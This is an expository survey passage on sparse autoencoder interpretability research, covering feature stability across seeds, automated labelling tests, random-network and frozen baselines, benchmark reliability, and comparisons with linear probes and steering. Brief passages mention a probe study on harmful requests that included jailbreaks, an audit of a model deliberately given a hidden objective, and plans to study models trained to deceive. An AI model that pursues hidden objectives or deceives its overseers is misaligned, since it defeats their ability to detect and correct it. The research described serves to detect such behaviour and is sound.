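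Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use the circles. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as "Two days from Monday is", which the models answered correctly about 60% of the time. They moved the activation for the named day to another day's place on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one for the other day. The circle therefore carries nearly all the information about the day that the model uses for this task. GPT-2 has the circle too but answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly, so finding a shape in a model does not show that the model can calculate with it.

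It is still unclear how common multi-dimensional features are. Engels and colleagues examined 1,000 groups of latents in GPT-2 and found few other shapes they could interpret. They could not tell whether such features are rare or their method misses most of them.

Curved features might also explain some of the differences between seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Usha Bhalla and colleagues on concept manifolds, which are curves or surfaces whose points represent different values of one concept. Bhalla and colleagues argue that several sets of atoms can describe such a concept equally well, so we should expect different runs to learn different sets. On this view, the unit to compare between runs would be the whole group of latents.

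### Consistency, identifiability and purpose

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, treat instability as an engineering problem. They want researchers to measure consistency routinely and choose methods that improve it, and they report a score of 0.80 for well-chosen TopK autoencoders. The score is the average similarity between paired latents from two dictionaries. Two dictionaries with this score could still disagree considerably, since the average would also be 0.80 if 60% of pairs had a similarity of 1.0 and 40% had a similarity of 0.5.

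Autoencoders that find more consistent features can reconstruct activations less accurately. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, a ReLU autoencoder had almost no unstable latents but accounted for 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for a TopK autoencoder with about as many active latents. The group avoided most of this loss by pooling the atoms of several runs, removing duplicates and starting a new autoencoder from those that reappeared most often. Arora and colleagues had also merged atoms from several runs.

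Agreement between sparse autoencoders depends on what the model has learned. The proportion of stable latents fell sharply when Gerasimov and colleagues used a GPT-2 with random weights.

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) asked when separate runs are guaranteed to agree. They call an autoencoder identifiable if separate runs with unlimited data give nearly the same atoms and the same amounts of each, apart from order and sign. This definition does not require knowing the true features.

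Agreement on the atoms is not enough. With the atoms a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (0.71, 0.71), there are two ways to write the vector (2, 1):

- 2 × a + 1 × b
- 1 × a + 1.41 × c

Both use two atoms and have no error, so two encoders could disagree about which latents are active even with identical dictionaries. Nelson and colleagues prove that this can happen in general, and give four conditions that nearly rule it out:

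- The reconstruction is accurate.
- The data cover the space densely.
- The atoms occur in sufficiently varied combinations.
- The atoms used for any two inputs are distinct enough that different amounts of them give clearly different sums.

The example fails the last condition, because a + b and 1.41 × c are the same vector. Nelson and colleagues also redesigned the TopK autoencoder, partly by allowing negative amounts so that one atom can represent both a direction and its opposite. Their version was more stable and had a lower reconstruction error. A fully identifiable autoencoder would learn the same latents in every run, but these could still include absorbed latents.

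Other researchers no longer expect to find one correct set of features. Leask and colleagues advise choosing the dictionary size that suits the task, and Paulo and Belrose describe a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the space of activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, recommends presenting latents as one valid approximate description and reporting how stable they are across seeds. Chao similarly argued in 1934 that a language's sounds can usually be grouped into phonemes in more than one valid way.

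The view that a dictionary is only one of several partial descriptions of a model fits the evidence from sizes and seeds well, but accepting it means giving up one of the original hopes for dictionaries. Elhage and colleagues wanted to list every feature in a model, which might have let people check, for instance, that it would never lie. If the list is only partial, a dictionary with no latent for lying doesn't establish that the model will never lie.

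## What a good score shows about a feature, 2021 to 2026

Researchers can find the same latent in every run without knowing what it responds to. Large dictionaries have too many latents for people to examine, so researchers usually have one language model describe each latent and another test the description. The average score on this test has become a standard measure of a dictionary's quality.

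### Writing a label and testing it

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a typical version of the procedure:

1. Run text through the model and collect up to 15 passages on which the latent is most active.
2. Ask a language model for a short description of what they have in common, such as "sentiment terms".
3. Assemble 100 test passages, 50 on which the latent is active to varying degrees and 50 random ones on which it is not.
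4. Give the description and the test passages to a separate model, and ask it which passages activate the latent.

The score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives 50%. The test resembles word intrusion, with a program in place of the human judges.

Suppose a latent responds to the names of weekdays, and its 50 active passages include ten each for Monday to Friday. Given the label "the word *Friday*", a perfect reader would accept ten of these and reject the other 40, along with all 50 random passages, for a score of 60%. Given the label "dates and times", the reader would accept all 50 active passages and perhaps three of the random ones, for a score of 97%. A label that is much too broad lowers the score only slightly, because random passages seldom contain anything close to what the latent responds to.

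This test is called detection, and it doesn't check which word in a passage activates the latent. A stricter test, fuzzing, marks tokens in each passage, sometimes the ones that activate the latent and sometimes others, and the model has to classify the marks as right or wrong. Simulation, the older method that Cunningham and colleagues used, predicts a separate activation for every token and takes much more compute.

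None of these tests checks whether the network uses the information in a latent. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, give a parallel from human vision. Researchers can read an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people will categorize the object.

### A neuron with three meanings

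Top examples can mislead people as well as programs. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT's last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences in a collection of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, the top sentences described events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described people taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Anyone using only one of these collections would have had a clear and plausible label for the neuron.

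To find out how common this was, the group showed annotators sets of ten sentences without telling them how the sentences had been chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons but in only 14% of the sets drawn at random, so the patterns in the top sentences were real. But both also found a pattern in 82% of the sets from random directions, so a clear pattern is no evidence that a neuron or direction has a special role in the model.

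BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, and each of the collections occupies its own region of the space. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to resemble each other and to differ from those in another collection. Similarly, the most northerly villages in Italy are Alpine and mostly German-speaking, while the most northerly in Norway are Arctic fishing villages. Each group has an obvious theme because places at the edge of a country tend to be near each other and so have a lot in common, but neither theme is what "north" means. Bolukbasi and colleagues also blame the annotators, some of whom found patterns much more readily than others.

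Some directions had a stable meaning. The group divided each collection into five bands by a neuron's activation and counted how often common words appeared in each band. Within a single collection, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the bands for between 23% and 30% of neuron-word pairs, against 1.7% expected by chance. Most of these trends did not hold in every collection. Only 1.6% of pairs showed the same trend in all four, though this is still far more than chance would produce.

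Sparse autoencoders avoid part of this problem, because most latents are inactive on most tokens and researchers can sample the whole range of activations, as Bricken and colleagues did. But if the examples and the test passages come from the same collection, a label can pass the test and still be wrong for other kinds of text.

### Latents from a random network

If random directions produce patterns, random networks might too. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. (Transformers are the kind of network behind most modern language models.) They also replaced the models' weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, and trained new autoencoders on these randomized models. As a control, they gave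 the trained model a new random vector for every token, so that even two occurrences of *cherry* had unrelated vectors.

The control's labels scored close to chance on the fuzzing test. Labels for the randomized networks scored much closer to labels for the trained networks, and in the largest model the results overlapped. The gap between randomized and trained networks was wider in the smallest models.

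The labels for the randomized networks were not necessarily wrong. A random network usually still gives different tokens different activations, so a latent that responds to *cherry* can be a correct description of something in the network. The sparse structure can also survive. If the input is a sum of a few atoms, x = Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

which is a sum with the same few amounts z and new atoms. Real networks have other steps between the multiplications, but Heap and colleagues found that small random networks preserved or even increased this kind of sparsity, including when the inputs were GloVe word vectors. They did not settle which effect mattered more in the Pythia models.

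They did find a measure that separated the trained networks from the randomized ones. For each latent, they calculated the entropy of its activity across tokens, which is low if the latent responds to only a few of them. In the trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the randomized networks, it generally stayed low.

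Commenters in a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, drew on the same difference. One pointed out that single-token latents are the easiest to label, and that the three latents sampled from random networks in the paper's appendix were all single-token. Another blamed the scoring method and would have bet heavily that latents from random networks are of much lower quality. The scrambled model of Bricken and colleagues had also produced many single-token latents.

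The replies are a convincing defence of the dictionaries, and Heap and colleagues state that they are not claiming that autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones. But those who replied concede the main point about the score. If latents for single tokens score highest, a dictionary with more of them can have a higher average, whether or not the network is trained.

### Recovering known features

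Korznikov and colleagues tested dictionaries on artificial data, where they knew the true features. They made 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each data vector from about 20 of them. They trained four kinds of autoencoder with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, matching the data in a way nobody can with a real model, where these numbers are unknown. They counted a feature as recovered if some dictionary atom had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

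| | Recovered, all equally common | Recovered, frequencies vary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

JumpReLU keeps a value only if it exceeds a learned threshold. A Matryoshka autoencoder is also trained to rebuild the data using only the first part of its dictionary, which encourages general features to appear there.

With equal frequencies, the three unsuccessful types still explained about 67% of the variance, and BatchTopK recovered only three of 3,200 features. TopK succeeded, so the data contained enough information to find the features. When frequencies varied, all four types explained about 71% of the variance.

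The 7–9% of features that the autoencoders recovered were almost all among the most common. Feature frequencies ranged from about three in a million to 6%, so the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences. The autoencoders therefore covered much of what usually occurs in the data but missed most of the features. This would be acceptable for summarizing the data, but it is a serious failure if the aim is to find a rare feature, such as one for deception.

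*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a more realistic test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Many of the features form trees, so that a feature like "golden retriever" can occur only with "dog", and some are correlated in other ways. Reconstruction was again a poor guide to the quality of the latents. Matryoshka autoencoders had the best latents but reconstructed the data poorly. Another type, which chooses latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next, reconstructed the data well without learning the right features. No type recovered the features perfectly.

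Korznikov and colleagues also tested their four types on this benchmark, and Matryoshka came last. They used different settings and a different measure of recovery, so the two results do not directly contradict each other, but the best type evidently depends on these choices.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound. Its data are built as sums of feature directions, as autoencoders assume, so a method that fails on it is unlikely to work on a real model. Success on artificial data is much weaker evidence about how a method will perform on a real one. TopK did very well on the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues, but had no such advantage in their experiments on a real model.

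### Dictionaries with random parts

For those experiments, Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents on a layer of Gemma 2 2B. They compared ordinary ones with three baselines that each had a random part:

- *Frozen decoder*: the atoms are random and never change.
- *Soft-frozen decoder*: the atoms start at random and can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
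- *Frozen encoder*: the encoder weights are random and never change, so training can adjust only the atoms and the thresholds for activity.

The best baseline scored close to a fully trained autoencoder on the three main measures: 0.87 against 0.90 for labels, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing.

The probing test uses labelled texts to choose the latent that best separates, say, one profession from others, then measures how accurately a simple classifier can do this from that latent alone. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50. The editing test copies some of one word's latents over another's. If it copies some from *Tokyo* to *Paris*, the model should place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

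These are the averages over three runs for BatchTopK with 160 active latents:

| | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single baseline achieved all the headline scores. The frozen decoder came closest in probing but did badly at editing, where the soft-frozen decoder was the best baseline despite its weaker probing scores. With five latents, even the best baseline made about a third more errors than the trained autoencoder. Across all the models and layers compared this way, the trained autoencoder was significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons, even with only three runs of each.

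The soft-frozen decoder is also much less random than its name suggests. If r is an atom's starting direction, an atom v of length 1 that has moved as far as the rule allows is

v = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is any direction at right angles to r. Training can choose u freely. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within a cosine of 0.8 of any starting direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵, and conclude that the baseline can't represent arbitrary features. But the atom can still have a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any feature. Two random directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.6 would be a very strong resemblance.

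This freedom to move seems to matter a great deal for reconstruction. With the same kind of random starting directions, atoms that could not move explained 43% of the variance, atoms that could move within the limit explained 79%, and completely free atoms explained 85%. Movement within the limit therefore accounted for more than four-fifths of the difference between fixed and free atoms.

The group also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which still leaves a learned part of length 0.31. Variance explained fell to 69%, but the probing and editing scores fell much less, to 0.64 and 0.68. This supports the argument that these two tests are not very sensitive to the exact direction of the atoms, but it does not show that a dictionary that had learned nothing would score the same.

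Each baseline also trains the parts that are not frozen. When the decoder is frozen, training still adjusts about 170 million encoder weights, which determine when each latent is active. The label and probing tests depend only on that activity, so good scores are not surprising even if the atoms are random. The frozen encoder is a fairer null baseline for these tests, and it did worse, with label scores above 0.7 for only about 30% of its latents and a probing score of 0.64.

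Even 0.64 is well above guessing, partly because the test uses labels to choose its latent. Among tens of thousands of random latents, for almost any concept, a few will fit by chance, and the test picks one of them. Some of the success that readers may attribute to the units therefore comes from the scoring procedure, as it does with many-to-one accuracy and with the analogy test's rule against answering with a word from the question.

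The editing score has a different weakness. An edit that changes nothing scores zero for changing the intended fact but close to 1 for preserving the others, so its average is about 0.5. On a layer of Llama 3 8B, one frozen-decoder baseline failed completely, with none of the variance explained and a probing accuracy of exactly 0.50, yet it scored 0.485 for editing. The fully trained autoencoder scored 0.527. That small difference is weak evidence of how good the baseline's latents were. The scores above 0.7 on Gemma are more informative, because an edit that changes nothing would not reach them.

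The experiments show that a high score on these tests is not enough to establish that a dictionary has found a model's features. They do not show that trained latents are no better than random ones, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of evaluation methods rather than a rejection of sparse autoencoders. The researchers recommend training all three baselines alongside any new kind of autoencoder and reporting the gap on each test separately. This is sensible, provided readers remember which parts of each baseline are random.

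### Testing the benchmarks

Many of these tests come from *SAEBench* (2025), a standard collection assembled by Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and colleagues. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), Chanin, who had helped build *SAEBench*, checked six of its measures by repeating them on the same autoencoder, applying them to artificial data with known features, and tracking them during training.

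Two measures, targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal, did badly. Targeted probe perturbation turns off the latents most important for recognizing one class, such as a profession, and tests whether this harms recognition of that class more than of others. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has learned a false association, for instance that all doctors are men. It then turns off the latents most closely linked to gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.

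When these tests turned off 500 latents, both scores fell during training, as if the autoencoders were getting worse. On the artificial data, the perturbation score at its usual setting of ten latents barely correlated with how well the atoms matched the true features. The bias-removal score's correlation with that match was 0.65 at ten latents but −0.64 at 500. Even at ten latents, a perfect dictionary scored lower on bias removal than 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both measures.

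The other measures were better but often too noisy to show the small differences that researchers want to detect. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka autoencoder with three seeds each. On several measures, including probing with one latent, a different variant scored best with each seed, so someone who ran the comparison once would have picked a winner largely by chance.

Noise in the test also affects how to interpret the frozen baselines. Chanin estimates that, for the version of one-latent probing that Korznikov and colleagues used, two single evaluations must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. Their main gap, between 0.72 and 0.69, is smaller than that. Averaging over three runs helps, but a noisy test can easily make two unequal dictionaries look equal.

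The most reliable measure in the audit was a newer probing test that uses 113 datasets instead of five. When Chanin repeated it on the same autoencoder, its scores varied by only about 0.2%. On the artificial data, ordinary probing also tracked the quality of the atoms fairly well, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 for combinations of features that the dictionary was large enough to include. But probing accuracy nears its maximum before the atoms closely match the features. With 16 latents, accuracy at detecting a single such feature was above 0.99 for almost every trained autoencoder, although the average cosine similarity between atoms and their matching features ranged from only 0.56 to 0.79.

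## Whether the features are useful, 2023 to 2026

Benchmarks like these mostly compare one dictionary with another. Someone who wants to detect harmful requests, or change what a chatbot writes about, can use other methods, most of which require fewer resources than training a sparse autoencoder (SAE). In early 2025, several groups compared SAEs with these alternatives.

### Few labels, wrong labels and unfamiliar text

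Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. For each text they recorded the activation of the last token at one layer of Gemma 2 9B. Their SAE probes worked as follows:

1. Run the activations through the encoder to get the latents.
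2. Average each latent over the positive training examples and over the negative ones.
3. Keep the 16 or 128 latents whose two averages differ most.
4. Train a simple linear classifier on those latents.

The alternatives were five standard classifiers trained directly on the activations, including a linear probe. The measure was AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.

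The group chose the best method for each task on separate validation data, as a practitioner who can't see the test answers would, and then measured whether having SAE probes among the options raised the test score. If they had tried many SAE probes and reported the best test score, some would have won by chance. With plenty of balanced examples, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score was slightly lower than without SAE probes.

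The group had expected SAEs to help most when labels were scarce or unreliable, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful latents is less likely to overfit. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, varied the share of positives from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half of the labels. SAE probes did not improve results on average in any of these conditions.

They also often did worse than a linear probe when the test texts differed from the training texts. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English texts with an AUC of 0.99, but it did not respond to the French phrase at all, and its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations of the texts.

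An earlier experiment at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes that use each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, their SAE probes beat the last-token alternatives 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2%. When they added to the comparison a linear probe that learns which tokens to weight most heavily, the figure fell to 8.7%. They write in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they had looked hard for a strong baseline.

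Brown clusters had also improved prediction only slightly at first, but they later helped parsers trained on few labels. One difference is that the clusters gave a parser information it lacked, since they summarized a much larger collection of unlabelled text. An SAE computes its latents from the same activation that a linear probe receives, so the latents can make the information in that activation easier to use but can't add any information about the text.

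### Detecting harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of SAEs on a safety task, in which they trained probes to recognize requests with harmful intent. Some of the harmful examples contained jailbreaks, wordings meant to get around a model's safety training. Some harmless examples quoted a harmful request but asked only how many words it contained. The final test used other collections of requests, with jailbreaks and ways of making harmless requests look harmful that were absent from the training data.

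A linear probe was almost perfect even on the unfamiliar requests, with an AUC above 0.999. No single SAE latent could fit the training set, but about 20 together could. Those latents also did well on new requests of the same kind, but clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat text closed only about half the gap.

Some of the loss came from the reconstruction, which had evidently dropped information useful to the probes. When the group trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, the AUC fell by only 0.002 on familiar kinds of request but by 0.048 on the unfamiliar data.

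A linear probe has an advantage in such tests because its training uses labels for the concept in question. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for poison and one for requests for instructions:

| Request | Poison | Instructions | Harmful? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How do I poison my neighbour? | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Which mushrooms are poisonous? | 1 | 0 | no |
| How do I bake bread? | 0 | 1 | no |

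Neither latent alone identifies the harmful request, but their sum does, with a threshold of 1.5. This works only if the dictionary has both latents. If it has no latent for instructions, a classifier limited to latents has to use the closest available substitute. A linear probe can learn any direction in the activations, including one that isn't useful for reconstructing them.

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that such experiments provide little evidence of whether SAEs have decomposed a model correctly, since even a perfect dictionary might not produce probes that generalize better than ordinary ones. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but that such a large one suggested that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts.

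Another participant in the discussion compared the task to commanding foreign troops whose idea of honour differs slightly from the commander's. Understanding their idea helps the commander predict what they will do, even though it is a poor guide to the commander's own idea of honour. A fairer test of an SAE might therefore be whether its latents predict the model's own behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request. This is a reasonable defence of the latents as descriptions of the model, but it doesn't help anyone who needs to detect harmful requests.

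### Steering with AxBench

Directions can also steer a model's output towards a concept, as the Golden Gate Bridge latent did. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested both detection and steering on two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer, they drew 500 concepts from the published descriptions of SAE latents. For each concept, the methods that learn from labels received 144 short texts, half of which contained the concept.

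The simplest of these methods is difference in means:

w = (average activation with the concept) − (average activation without it)

Mikolov and colleagues had similarly averaged the differences between pairs of word vectors. The dot product of an activation with the concept's vector w detects the concept, and adding a multiple of w to the activation steers the model towards it.

Another language model rated each steered response from 0 to 2 for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a response full of the concept but written in gibberish scores zero. These are averages over the four layers:

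| | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with its published description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen using the labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
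| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | not tested |

The concepts came from the latents' descriptions, yet the latents detected them poorly. Using the labelled texts to choose a latent raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917, so much of the problem lay in the descriptions. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that the automatic descriptions tend to be about individual tokens and miss more abstract ideas. But 0.917 is hardly better than the score from counting words, which doesn't require the model's activations, so many of the test texts must have been easy to tell apart by vocabulary alone.

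The table also shows that detection and steering are different problems, since the linear probe was one of the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE latents. This is probably because a good detector subtracts whatever tends to accompany the concept without being part of it. In the earlier three-latent example, the encoder weights (1, −0.75) detected the atom (1, 0) because the −0.75 cancelled an overlapping atom. Adding those weights to an activation would also push it away from that other atom, which may represent something that belongs in the text.

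Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that better labels can make the latents useful for steering. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where people tag posts by subject, such as "baseball". They matched latents to the tags that those latents predicted best, removed latents that seemed to have little influence on the output, and kept the 50 best pairs for each forum. With the tags from several forums, steering Gemma 2 9B scored about as high as LoRA had in AxBench, although prompting still did better. Random latents with their published descriptions scored about as badly as before, which supports the claim that selection and labelling caused the improvement.

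The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks, however, because the LoRA score comes from the original AxBench concepts. The new tags seem to be easier, since prompting also scored higher with them, so LoRA might have improved too. Jørgensen and Hansen also chose a separate steering strength for each latent. They describe AxBench as using the same strength for all latents, but the AxBench paper describes choosing one for each concept, so this probably doesn't explain the improvement. Jørgensen and Hansen's method also needs labelled data, which removes much of the reason for preferring an SAE when the concept is already known.

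### What an intervention can show

Jørgensen and Hansen regard steering as controlled damage to a model, better suited to research than to products, but they think a successful steering experiment can confirm a latent's label. The label "baseball" might fit a latent only in one collection of text, as the labels for BERT's neurons did. If turning the latent up makes the model write about baseball, that is evidence for the label that does not depend on the collection.

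This kind of test, which researchers on word classes could not run, can still fail to show which of several labels is right. A latent for baseball, one for sport in general and one for American summers might all make the model write about baseball. A judge asked only whether the response mentions baseball could not tell them apart, so a researcher would also have to check whether the latent makes the model write about tennis or barbecues.

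Hu and colleagues describe this as the difference between causal relevance and causal role. An intervention can show that changing a component affects behaviour without showing what the component does. In their example from neuroscience, suddenly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its song at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The immediate effect came partly from the disturbance to other regions. The reverse problem can occur in language models, where later components may partly compensate for a disabled one, so a small effect does not prove that the disabled component was unimportant.

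Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation a component performs and deriving predictions that competing explanations don't share. The predictions should specify where and when an effect will appear, and which later quantities will change or stay the same. They also recommend treating the choice of unit itself as a hypothesis.

That choice is particularly hard to test by steering. If f is some measure of the output and the changes are small, their effects roughly add up:

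f(x + a + b) − f(x) ≈ [f(x + a) − f(x)] + [f(x + b) − f(x)]

If a is the direction for "blue" and b is the direction for "square", a single "blue square" latent that points along a + b will produce much the same text as the two separate latents together. We would therefore expect steering to succeed whichever way the dictionary divides them. Korznikov and colleagues also found that dictionaries with partly random directions could match trained ones at causal editing, which is another reason for caution about treating successful steering as evidence that a dictionary has found the right units.

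### Finding what nobody thought to look for

All the practical comparisons so far began with a concept that someone had already named. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that researchers should instead look for an advantage in discovering unknown concepts. Unlike probing and steering, discovery doesn't start with a known concept, so there are no labelled examples for training a competing linear probe. A researcher might look for unknown concepts that bias a model's answers, or for unsuspected details in medical text that predict patients' health.

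Many criticisms of dictionaries also matter less when the goal is to explore data. A dictionary that misses most of a model's features can still find a few surprising ones, and researchers can check each of these separately. It doesn't matter much if another seed would have found different ones. Dictionaries should be compared with other ways of exploring data, such as clustering, searching or reading it.

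The groups with the negative results had some success of this kind. Smith and colleagues looked for the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests and found one that seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions, so a probe could have scored well without learning anything about harm. They corrected the data before running the main comparison, so an SAE contributed to the linear probe's excellent results.

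Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a collection of human and AI-written texts, where the AI texts more often ended with a full stop. In a well-known set of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical, one latent's predictions repeatedly differed from the labels, and the latent often seemed to be right. A majority vote of three language models put the share of wrong labels at 25%. On the mislabeled sentences, this latent was considerably more accurate than a linear probe trained on the original labels.

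But a linear probe could also reveal both flaws. Running it over a lot of other text showed that it responded to punctuation, and its disagreements with the grammar marks pointed to many errors of the same kind. The SAE still had a practical advantage, because descriptions of its latents were already online. An SAE also separates several possible explanations, while a probe gives only one direction that may mix them.

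The same thing happened in an audit that Marks helped design, in which investigators looked for an objective deliberately hidden in a model. SAEs at first seemed the best tool for part of the task, but searching the training data by meaning also worked well. Marks concluded that interpretability of any kind is necessary less often than it had seemed.

Marks sees more promise in cases where people know what they want to remove but have no data that isolates it. In one experiment, a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies had learned to rely on gender. Researchers read the descriptions of the latents it used and switched off those connected with gender, without needing examples labelled for gender. Deleting gendered words later also worked, so the task was easier than it had appeared. Marks still thinks the method could work where deleting words would not. Another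 participant suspected that people who could afford the interpretability work could usually collect the missing data.

Circuit tracing is a more ambitious use of sparse units. Researchers replace parts of a model with units similar to SAE latents, then draw a graph of how the active units influence one another and the output. The full graphs are enormous, so researchers have to prune them and sometimes group units by hand. One participant in the same discussion liked this work as a way to generate hypotheses, partly because researchers no longer assume that the units are the model's true ones, but thought it unclear whether such methods generate better hypotheses than techniques that need no access to the model's activations. The participant also compared SAEs to clustering algorithms, and Marks largely agreed.

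### Latents as a guide to texts

Dictionaries can also help people study a collection of texts. For this purpose, a latent must pick out something real in the texts, but the language model need not use it. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on vectors for about 425,000 scientific abstracts. Some latents corresponded to specialized topics and others to qualities such as humorous writing. Users could adjust search results by changing the amount of a latent in the query's vector.

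*Disentangling language change* (Matthews, Dubreuil and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to a single French word, *indigène*. The word means "indigenous", and in the French colonies it became a legal category with harsh consequences for the people it covered. The group took 210,305 sentences containing the word from books published between 1825 and 1950, computed a vector for each occurrence, and trained an SAE with 4,096 latents on these vectors. Language models then labelled the latents and tested the labels.

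As the group expected, botanical and zoological uses gave way to legal and ethnic ones. After 1875, latents for native plants became less active and latents for colonial administration became more active. The average vectors for the five 25-year periods were almost identical, so comparing them would not have revealed the change.

They had not expected a latent about sugar. French writers called sugar from home-grown beets *indigène*, to distinguish it from the "exotic" sugar of the colonies. Another latent led them to sentences about local priests in Catholic missions in China. These discoveries are modest, but they are the kind that the argument for discovery would lead us to expect, and anyone can check them by reading the sentences and the history of the period.

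The labels are less certain. Only 281 of the 4,096 latents (6.9%) passed the group's test for being highly interpretable, which used just six sentences per latent. If the model that tested the labels had tossed a coin for each sentence and answered with full confidence, about 64 latents would still have passed. The 281 are far more than chance would produce, but some of their descriptions may well be wrong. The group also found near-duplicates, such as several latents for native plants, and checked that none of these contradicted the overall trend.

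Joh and Yu (2026), in *Beyond Top Words*, used latents in place of words in a topic model. They trained SAEs on document vectors, treated each active latent as a word and its activation as a word count, and fitted latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a standard topic model. They then measured how well the topics matched categories that people had assigned. The table gives F-scores for three collections:

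| | 20 Newsgroups | Web of Science | Reuters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LDA with words | 0.367 | 0.515 | 0.345 |
| Best of five newer topic models | 0.577 | 0.551 | 0.254 |
| LDA with SAE latents | 0.677 | 0.575 | 0.319 |

Four of the five newer models used the same document vectors, so the vectors alone don't explain the gains on the first two collections. On Reuters, ordinary words worked better, although latents did slightly better when the score gave rare categories equal weight.

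The settings that gave the best topics did not give the clearest latents. At one dictionary size on the 20 Newsgroups collection, raising the number of active latents per document from 8 to 32 improved the F-score from 0.56 to 0.66 but reduced the share of latents with reliable labels from 35% to 14%. Chang and colleagues had found a similar conflict between prediction and interpretability in topic models in 2009. Joh and Yu dealt with the conflict by using all the latents to find the topics and only latents with tested labels to describe them.

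### Changes of priority in the laboratories

After their own experiment and similar results elsewhere, Smith and colleagues at DeepMind made basic research on SAEs a lower priority. They argued that if SAEs were a great advance, it should be easier to find tasks where they beat simpler methods. They planned instead to study differences between versions of a model, models deliberately trained to deceive, and models that reason in writing before they answer. They thought the field had probably invested too much in SAEs, but kept them as a tool for investigating puzzling behaviour and faulty data. For routine monitoring they recommended linear probes, which need little computation and had worked better than they expected.

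Anthropic used natural language autoencoders, which also work without labels, in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6. They turn activations directly into sentences, so auditors do not have to describe thousands of latents first. Auditors still have to check whether the sentences are true of the model.
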